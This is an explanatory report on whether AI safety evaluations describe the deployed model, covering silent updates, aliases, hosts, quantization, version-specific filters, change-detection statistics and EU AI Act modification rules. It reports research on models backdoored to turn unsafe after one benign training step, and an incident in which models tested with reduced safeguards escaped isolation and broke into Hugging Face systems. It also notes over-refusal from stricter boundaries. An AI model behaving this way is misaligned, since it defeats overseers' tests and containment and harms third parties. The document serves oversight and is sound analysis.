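They also built such models in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before an update and badly after it. The altered Llama gave safe answers to 95.4 percent of harmful requests in one benchmark before the update, but only 8.5 percent after one training step on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions. The same step left the unaltered Llama at about 97 percent. When the step used mathematics problems instead, the altered model stayed at 92.3 percent, so the hidden behaviour depended on the kind of data in the update.

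The theorem shows that fragile models can exist, not that they are common, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them. It also doesn't cover a new system prompt or retriever, because neither changes the weights. Quantization changes the weights without training, and it raises a similar problem. Wee and colleagues' method shows that two models with identical 16-bit outputs can round differently, so testing those outputs can't establish how the 4-bit build will behave.

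Evaluators can still inspect the weights, or apply trial updates and test the resulting models, as Bakman and colleagues recommend. The vendor can also repeat the paired comparison on the updated model. The theorem is no reason to distrust that result until someone trains the model again.

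## Which version AI companies test and which version users get

A vendor that rents a model over the internet may not find out when the developer retrains it, because the developer can replace the weights and keep the name. The vendor's office assistant would then send its requests to the same address and get answers from a different version. To rely on the developer's published results, the vendor needs to know which version the developer tested and whether its own requests reach that version.

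### The versions behind system cards

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards or model cards, the reports that accompany a release. During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. These can behave differently from one another and from the one the company releases. Companies also test versions with some safeguards removed, to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

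Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined recent safety documents from nine developers and found that only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Suppose three snapshots completed 31, 38 and 35 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The company would report 38 percent even if it released the third snapshot, so the figure is a sensible estimate of the worst case but not a measurement of the released model.

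OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. Customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the scores. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro also uses the model family's name. Its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusals and other safety measures changed from Gemini 3 Pro. This helps customers compare releases, but the card doesn't identify which snapshot of either model was tested.

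A model can also change after its system card appears. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the updated model with the 15 August version, appeared on 27 October. For the 24 days in between, the original card described an older version. The company estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent, so the old results were probably too pessimistic on this subject, but a different update could just as well make old results too optimistic.

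A year later, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety card for an update to those two models, which kept their names. The card covers jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, so a customer who cites a score from it should also record the date.

Changes shortly before release matter too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the two models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted which dangerous requests they refuse. A refusal rate measured before that adjustment would describe a version that customers never got. Retesting only the jailbreaks would not be enough, because a stricter boundary can also make the models refuse more harmless requests.

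### Settings for different questions

A company that wants to know how often its product refuses harmful requests should test the released snapshot with the prompts, tools and filters that users get. If it wants to know how much damage the model could do, it should test the model with the strongest tools and the fewest safeguards. A single model card can contain both kinds of result.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's refusals at the lowest reasoning settings and its capabilities at the highest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company used the highest settings to get "an upper bound of capabilities". The company's governance framework from May treats one-time capability tests as a lower bound, because better scaffolds may later get more out of the same model. Both descriptions can be right, because the highest setting gives the best result among the settings tested, but a customer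 with a better scaffold may still exceed it.

Some capability tests use a version of a model that customers never get. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations were "operating with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". During the evaluations, the models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence about what the models could do and about OpenAI's containment, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* similarly notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

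Developers also reuse results across products. GPT-5.5 Pro runs GPT-5.5 with extra computation in parallel. The blog 4o4-ai quotes the GPT-5.5 card as stating that OpenAI tested Pro separately only "in certain cases", where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". Most of the safety results for Pro therefore come from the ordinary version. OpenAI may be right that the extra computation doesn't matter, but customers need to know that this is a judgement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, also relies on earlier work, describing the model's safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Similar measures don't guarantee similar results, so GPT-5.2 still needs its own scores.

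### What leads OpenAI to assess a model again

OpenAI's main internal rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under these rules, the company does not deploy models that reach the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Models that reach the Critical threshold also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

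New evidence can change a model's risk rating. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then ran more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model reached that level. A customer who had read only the first assessment would have had an outdated rating.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company still used the High and Critical thresholds to rate GPT-6.2 in November.

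A second document, OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets California and EU law, which have their own triggers. For each model it accepts as safe enough, OpenAI records a justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is close to what a customer needs, because it commits OpenAI to considering in advance what could make its conclusion out of date. But a customer can use those conditions only if OpenAI publishes them.

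Legal compute thresholds help determine which models OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, but the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a short news summary, OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk. The formal review that the summary mentions, due at least once every 12 months, covers the framework rather than each model.

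These triggers would probably miss most of the changes that affect the office assistant. The governance framework is about severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The assistant's refusal rate on requests for help with petty fraud could fall by 20 percentage points without bringing the model any closer to that level. The vendor therefore can't take the lack of a new assessment as evidence that ordinary refusals haven't changed.

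### Reviews between research, staff use and release

A change in who uses a model can also lead to a new review. On 18 November 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The report summarises the stages as follows:

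| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The move to staff use is a large change in configuration even if the weights stay the same. A previously isolated model can now reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's Slack messages. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of staff sessions with its coding agent, Codex. It also installs classifiers against cyber and biological misuse, configured as they will be for the public, so that staff use tests them on real work.

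Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, including automated attacks. Outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

Staff use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures that the company saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught them. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring.

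A research setup can also be larger than anything customers use. 日本時事新聞 describes 10,000 agents that worked together on a mathematics problem. Results from such a setup could overstate what an ordinary user can do, but they may also reveal failures that appear only when many agents interact.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would add a check before the first of these moves. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence.

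### What a model's name promises

After release, customers choose a model by naming it in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a new version at any time. Others are snapshot identifiers, which should always refer to the same version.

The model behind an alias can change while the name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found in DeepSeek's release notes that the company moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Google warns in its documentation that its automatically updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic tells customers that its aliases "update over time".

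The form of the name is a poor guide. Many snapshot identifiers contain a date, but since the Claude 4.6 generation Anthropic has used identifiers without one that still refer to fixed snapshots. A customer has to read the documentation, and often it isn't there:

| What the developer makes public | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
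| An explanation of how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias currently uses | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |

Chatbot users get even less information. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a service for programmers disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. A researcher who tests ChatGPT in a browser therefore can't assume that a program requesting a similarly named model will get the same behaviour.

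Even a fixed snapshot identifier guarantees, at best, only that the weights are the same. The provider can still change a hidden system prompt, a retrieval tool or a safety filter. It may also use a router, software that decides which model or setting handles each request. A router could send short questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one, and a change in that rule would alter the answers without changing any weights. None of the providers in the study disclosed the chosen route in its responses.

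Fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model. The provider can also change its acceptable-use rules separately from the model. All nine developers apply their content policies to the whole service, so a customer can't tell which policy was in force when the developer tested a given snapshot.

The office assistant's vendor should still request a fixed snapshot if it can. This removes one important source of change and gives the vendor time to test the next version before switching. The vendor should also save the identifier the provider returns with each reply, although customers can't independently check that it is accurate.

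### One model, several hosts

The vendor may buy access from a cloud company rather than from the developer. Cloud companies run models on their own servers, and the same model name can mean different things at different companies.

The version a company tests and the version users get can have different filters. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply. Azure could therefore block a request that the model would answer, which would make the product look safer than a test through OpenAI suggested. The filters could also block harmless requests, so moving to Azure can raise over-refusal.

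Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it served each model. It ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same weights. A customer who moved from Together AI to Groq would therefore not know the new precision, even though quantization can change a model's refusals.

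Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Such a delay can help a vendor that needs the old version for a paired test, but it can also leave customers on a model the developer no longer offers.

Replicate, another host, identifies versions more reliably. It labels each one with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files, so changing even one bit of a file would almost certainly change the hash. An evaluator who saves the hash can request the same version months later and compare it with a new one. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, and serving conditions such as batch size can change without changing the hash.

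### Two audits of public documentation

*Silent Updates* uses the term "chain of custody" for the link from a published evaluation to the model that answers a user. In criminal cases, the phrase refers to records of who has handled a piece of evidence. To establish the chain for a model, an outsider would need to identify the tested version, confirm that it is still available, and verify that it is the version answering requests.

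None of the nine developers published enough for an outsider to do all of this. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it tested. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, and six compared the safety of successive versions, but customers had no way to connect those results to a particular reply.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a similar audit of 13 providers, seven of them developers and six of them hosts. It looked for three things in their public documentation:

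- a versioned name for the model that the company evaluated
- an identifier that shows customers which version is serving them
- an account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation, or limit what the old one covers

No provider met the full standard. The two audits agree, but they probably include many of the same companies. Both also depend on what companies make public, so a company might keep excellent internal records and still fail. *Silent Updates* relied on one author to score the developers, though the other then checked the evidence behind the scores.

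The ICML audit also included four small probes of live systems. The first examined replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would misclassify. The second compared different services running DeepSeek V3, the third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated prompts under deterministic settings for 30 days. The results showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the service, the language and the date.

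The four probes provide different kinds of evidence. Variation between languages shows that an English result may not apply to other languages, but it can occur without any hidden change, since one fixed model can treat English and Swahili requests differently. Differences between services and over time are more relevant to silent updates, but they could also come from filters, numerical precision or batching. The researchers conclude that they can't attribute the variations to a particular mechanism, because the public record doesn't tie the services to a known version.

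### Tests for a substituted model

A customer who can't verify a model's identity can at least check whether its behaviour has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing systems built on language models, proposes a simple statistic for two consecutive versions of a system, *t* and *t* + 1:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person, so *D* is the flip rate with outcome types as labels. The framework recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that reflects changing use, which can catch problems the old requests don't cover.

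The vendor needs to check the content of the answers as well as *D*. A high value of *D* may mean that the new version has corrected old mistakes, and *D* doesn't capture every new mistake. If the office assistant used to give the right deadline for a tax form and now gives the wrong one, *D* doesn't change, because both versions count as having "answered".

A more sensitive approach is to compare the wording of replies. The tester picks a prompt that leaves the model undecided, samples many replies, and counts how often each word appears. Suppose the tested version, asked to name a colour, picks blue 60 percent of the time, and its replacement picks blue 50 percent of the time. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates, the number of replies needed from each version is about

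*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, known as its power, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Smaller differences need many more replies:

| First version picks blue | Second version picks blue | Replies needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 380 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
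| 60% | 59% | 37,800 |

The last row could describe a router that sends a random 10 percent of requests to the replacement and the rest to the original. The overall rate for blue then falls only to 59 percent, and the tester would need about a hundred times as many replies to detect the change as for a complete replacement. If the router sends only long or difficult requests to the replacement, a short question about colours might never reach it.

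Using many different prompts gives the test more chances to find a difference, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Frequent testing leads to more false alarms too. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year. Cutting that rate to 0.1 percent would reduce this to about one every three years, but the test in the first row would then need about 840 replies from each version instead of 380.

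The tester also needs a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model's published weights and compare the results with a host's. With a closed model, a customer can only compare today's replies with ones saved earlier. If the provider has served a different version from the one in the system card since the first day, both sets of replies would come from the wrong version and the test would not detect the mismatch.

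Ordinary serving noise, such as the effect of batch size, can also cause a false alarm in a very large test. The tester therefore needs a null comparison here too, between two samples from a service known not to have changed.

A vendor can't tell from a difference in wording whether the product has become less safe. The new version might choose green more often and still refuse exactly the same requests. Testing refusals addresses that more important question directly, but often takes more data. If each version gets a separate set of prompts, reliably detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 97 to 95 percent takes about 1,500 prompts per version. A vendor could run the smaller wording test every day, and the full safety test whenever the wording test detects a change and at regular intervals in case it misses one.

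Researchers have developed efficient black-box methods for detecting silent updates, but customers may not be allowed to use them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking or had rules against competing products that could plausibly cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly banned using its service for benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause on competing products, and according to news reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. A vendor checking its own assistant is in a different position from a rival developer, but it should read its contract before building a large test.

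### Filters trained on an earlier version

Updating a model can also break a safety filter that has not itself changed. Some filters read the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. These filters need little extra computation because the model has already calculated the numbers. But each filter is trained to interpret one particular model's embeddings, and further training of that model can change what the numbers mean.

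In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much change such a filter can tolerate. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a simple classifier on embeddings from two small Qwen models. They then altered the embeddings of the test comments but left the classifier unchanged. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

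The classifiers' performance started at 85 to 90 percent. It hardly changed when the size of the disturbance, σ, was below 0.01, but by 0.028 it had fallen to about 50 percent. Average confidence fell only from 85 to 73 percent, and the classifiers made roughly three quarters of their mistakes with confidence above 80 percent. A company that monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure. To detect it, the company would have needed new examples labeled by humans.

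The paper describes a disturbance of 0.02 as a 2 percent change that turns the embedding by about one degree, but its formula for random noise implies a turn of about 31 degrees. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, while the embedding itself has a length of 1. A turn that large would make the collapse far less surprising. Either the classifiers are much less fragile than the headline result suggests, or the formula doesn't describe the experiment correctly.

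Sahoo and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain. In one version of the test, they moved every embedding in the same direction by the same amount, and the classifier's ROC-AUC fell to near chance in this version too. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and this shift should raise or lower them all almost equally, leaving their order nearly unchanged. Someone should replicate the experiment before a company uses its thresholds.

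The researchers also simulated the disturbances instead of training a filter on one real version of a model and running it on the next, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. Their claim that safety training makes a model's embeddings harder to classify is uncertain, because they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, and the difference in size could explain the gap.

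Their practical advice is better supported than their numerical results. They recommend treating each filter as specific to one version of a model and retraining it after every update. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the meaning of each number in an embedding fixed, so a company has no reason to assume an old filter still works. At a minimum, it should run the filter on labelled examples from the new version before release.

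A filter that reads the text with its own model avoids this problem, because the update doesn't change the filter's embeddings. The filter can still do worse if the new version writes differently, for instance by spreading harmful instructions across a long, cheerful answer. The vendor of the office assistant can't inspect a cloud provider's filter, but it can send harmful and harmless requests through the complete service after each update and count how many get through.

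## How regulators decide whether a changed model is the same model

The office assistant runs on a 4-bit copy of the developer's model, with the vendor's own system prompt and search loop. Legally, the vendor may have built a new product without making a new model. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a product with a purpose, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can serve thousands of products. The Act and its guidance have different tests for when a change to a system or a model matters, and none of these tests includes a refusal rate.

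### Changes to a high-risk system

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including safety components of regulated products and systems for listed purposes in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before placing a high-risk system on the market or putting it into service, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. An assistant sold for ranking job applicants would need this assessment, but an ordinary office assistant wouldn't.

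Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" of such a system. A change after release counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it does one of two things:

- affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements
- alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed

The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

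Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, tries this definition on a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. He finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

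- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

The third change most resembles a new temperature or system prompt, because the code and training data stay the same but the risk may change. The fourth depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated a new model.

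The Act's wording leaves room for disagreement even about the basic criterion. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, but Recital 128, which is explanatory text, refers to any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. A vendor who switches a model from 16-bit to 4-bit precision makes a change that may affect accuracy and robustness. Whether the change has affected compliance depends on test results, and the definition doesn't specify how large a difference has to be.

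Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risk, including new tools, new data sources, agent scaffolds, reconfigured filters, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. This list would cover most of the configuration changes that experiments have found to matter, but in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

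A system can also get worse without anyone modifying it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold from the first one's risk scores. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes the distribution of its scores, so the second receives inputs outside the range its maker tested. The update may not count as a substantial modification of the first system, and nobody has modified the second. A safety filter that uses a model's embeddings could fail in a similar way when the model is updated.

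When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, allows the manufacturer to skip tests of aspects that the modification didn't affect. That is sensible for a machine with a new motor housing but riskier for a language model, because an edit to one behaviour can change another. xAI found this when instructions about tone led Grok to repeat hateful posts.

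### Changes planned in advance

Under the definition, providers can update a system without having it reassessed if they planned the update in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) applies this to systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment costs more but leaves room for later updates. If the office assistant's vendor needed an assessment, it could include three numerical precisions, a range of temperatures and two search tools from the start, then switch among them freely.

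Documenting planned changes works well for configurations the provider can test beforehand, but not for future training. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered whether a developer could calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique that could do so and doubted that one would appear soon. A provider can therefore describe a planned update in its documentation without knowing how the update will change the model's behaviour.

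Small updates can also add up. If a vendor accepts any rise in the harm rate below 2 points, five updates that each add 1.5 points will all pass, raising the rate by 7.5 points in total. Schnurr raises the possibility of a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. He also warns against reading the definition so broadly that providers stop improving their products. CERRE's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow reading, but the concern is reasonable because a vendor who needs a new assessment for every correction may leave a known fault in place.

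### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

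One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so these standards should help make terms like "robustness" specific enough to check. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Providers planning for 2027 therefore have few criteria for judging whether a change affects compliance.

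Article 111(2) of the Act also gives older products a grace period, exempting most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply until their design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the 2026 amendment clarified the scope of this grace period. The grace period gives vendors a strong reason to describe an update as minor, because a significant change would bring the whole system under the rules for the first time.

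### The original developer's changes

Whether a changed general-purpose model counts as the same model depends on who changed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original provider does after the main pretraining run starts as part of one model's lifecycle. The guidelines define "model" broadly because techniques such as quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A 4-bit copy released by the developer is therefore the same model as the 16-bit original, and so is a version the developer has trained for six more months.

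Test results from an earlier version may not apply to a later one, even when both count as the same model. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its life. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Because all versions count as one model, these duties continue after each update, and a developer can't escape them by arguing that it has only released a variant.

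The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when another company changes the model. Under the guidelines, this company, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

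Engineers commonly estimate training computation as

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. To reach the threshold, a modifier would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary changes come nowhere near it:

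| Change to the 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.002% |
| Quantization with 250,000 tokens of calibration text | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000002% |
| New system prompt, retriever or scaffold | 0 | 0% |

The quantization row overstates training compute because it counts the operations needed to run the calibration text through the model, which involves no training. Round-to-nearest quantization needs no calibration text.

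If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would still use only about 0.014 percent of the second threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It also has reasons for the rule that are unrelated to refusals. A new provider has to document its training data and adopt a copyright policy, and a vendor who has only rounded the weights has no new data to document. A threshold based on computation is therefore a sensible way to decide who should write those documents.

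The threshold makes less sense as a measure of risk, which the Commission also uses it for. It argues in its guidelines that a modification above the threshold can be expected to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. But a small modification can have unforeseen effects too. Bakman and colleagues deliberately altered a model so that one harmless training step made it respond unsafely to most harmful requests. Smaller losses of safety have also followed ordinary quantization and fine-tuning.

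The rule also treats identical copies differently depending on who makes them. If the developer makes a 4-bit copy, the copy remains part of a model that the developer must keep assessing. The vendor could make the same copy with the same software and take on no duties as a model provider, because the change falls far below the threshold. The vendor may still have duties for the finished product, but only if it falls under the rules for systems.

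In principle, the Commission could disregard the threshold, because it is only an indication and the actual criterion is whether the change is significant. The guidelines don't explain how anyone would show that a modification made with little computation was significant.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Providers of the most advanced models can follow more detailed rules. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties.

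The Code uses a much wider idea of change than the one-third rule. In its glossary, one model can have many versions, including versions with different tools or safeguards. When a provider assesses systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that contribute to the risk, such as the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. Under the Code, providers should also test models under conditions that match their expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

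A provider that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe each version on the market, how the versions' safeguards differ, and how the provider intends the model to behave. This last part includes the system prompt itself and the topics on which the model should refuse requests.

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same words. A provider might write, for example, that its argument assumes every service offering the model has a filter against biological weapons. If a cloud company then served the model without the filter, the provider would know that the argument no longer held.

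Measure 7.6 sets out when the provider has to update the report. The general test is whether the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument. The Code lists five examples of such grounds, and the second column below adds a possible case of each:

| Ground for an update | Possible case |
|---|---|
| A condition listed under Measure 7.2 has come true | A host serves the model without the assumed filter |
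| The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, or will | The provider adds a tool, trains the model further or lets it reason for longer |
| Its use or its place in other systems has changed materially, or will | Customers start running a chat model as an agent |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | An agent breaks out of a test environment |
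| New developments show that the old assessment was materially inaccurate | Researchers find that the judge missed many harmful answers |

The second ground lists further training, additional tools and more computation while the model is answering. OpenAI made the third kind of change when it gave ChatGPT users a slider for reasoning effort. Quantization and new system prompts aren't listed, but they would still count if they materially changed what the model tends to do.

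If the provider decides to change the model, it has to complete a full risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. If the trigger is something else, such as customers' new scaffolds, the provider has a reasonable time to do both after it finds out. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't appear to require companies that modify a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may not find out quickly.

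It isn't clear whether an edit to the system prompt is a change to the model for this purpose. The report has to include the prompt, which suggests the prompt matters. But the glossary's examples of versions are different fine-tuning, different tools and different safeguards, and a rewritten prompt fits none of these unless it serves as a safeguard. The update behind Grok's antisemitic posts was live for only 16 hours. A provider that treated such an edit as outside the rule on deliberate changes could have released and withdrawn it before anyone assessed it.

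A provider must also send a new report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing about the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting has changed, a more capable model will come out within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified. Each updated report needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. With these details, linking a result to a version would be much easier than it is with most public system cards.

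However, customers may never see the report. The AI Office receives all of it except what national security law requires the provider to remove. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The vendor of the office assistant may therefore be unable to read the conditions under which the developer's safety argument would fail, even if the vendor's own changes have created one of them.

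The Code also covers only systemic risks. It names four that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others, but they probably wouldn't need to write a new report if a changed model refused fewer requests for help with petty fraud.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

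Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider rely on earlier work when a model is close enough to one that it has already assessed. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, has to meet three conditions:

- It has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or it was on the market before the Code's publication.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
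- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The provider can then treat another model as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if three more conditions hold:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference, within a "negligible margin of error", on light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to that risk. The provider may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
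- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

A model that qualifies for a risk doesn't need an outside evaluation of that risk, and the provider doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to study it or publish a summary of the report.

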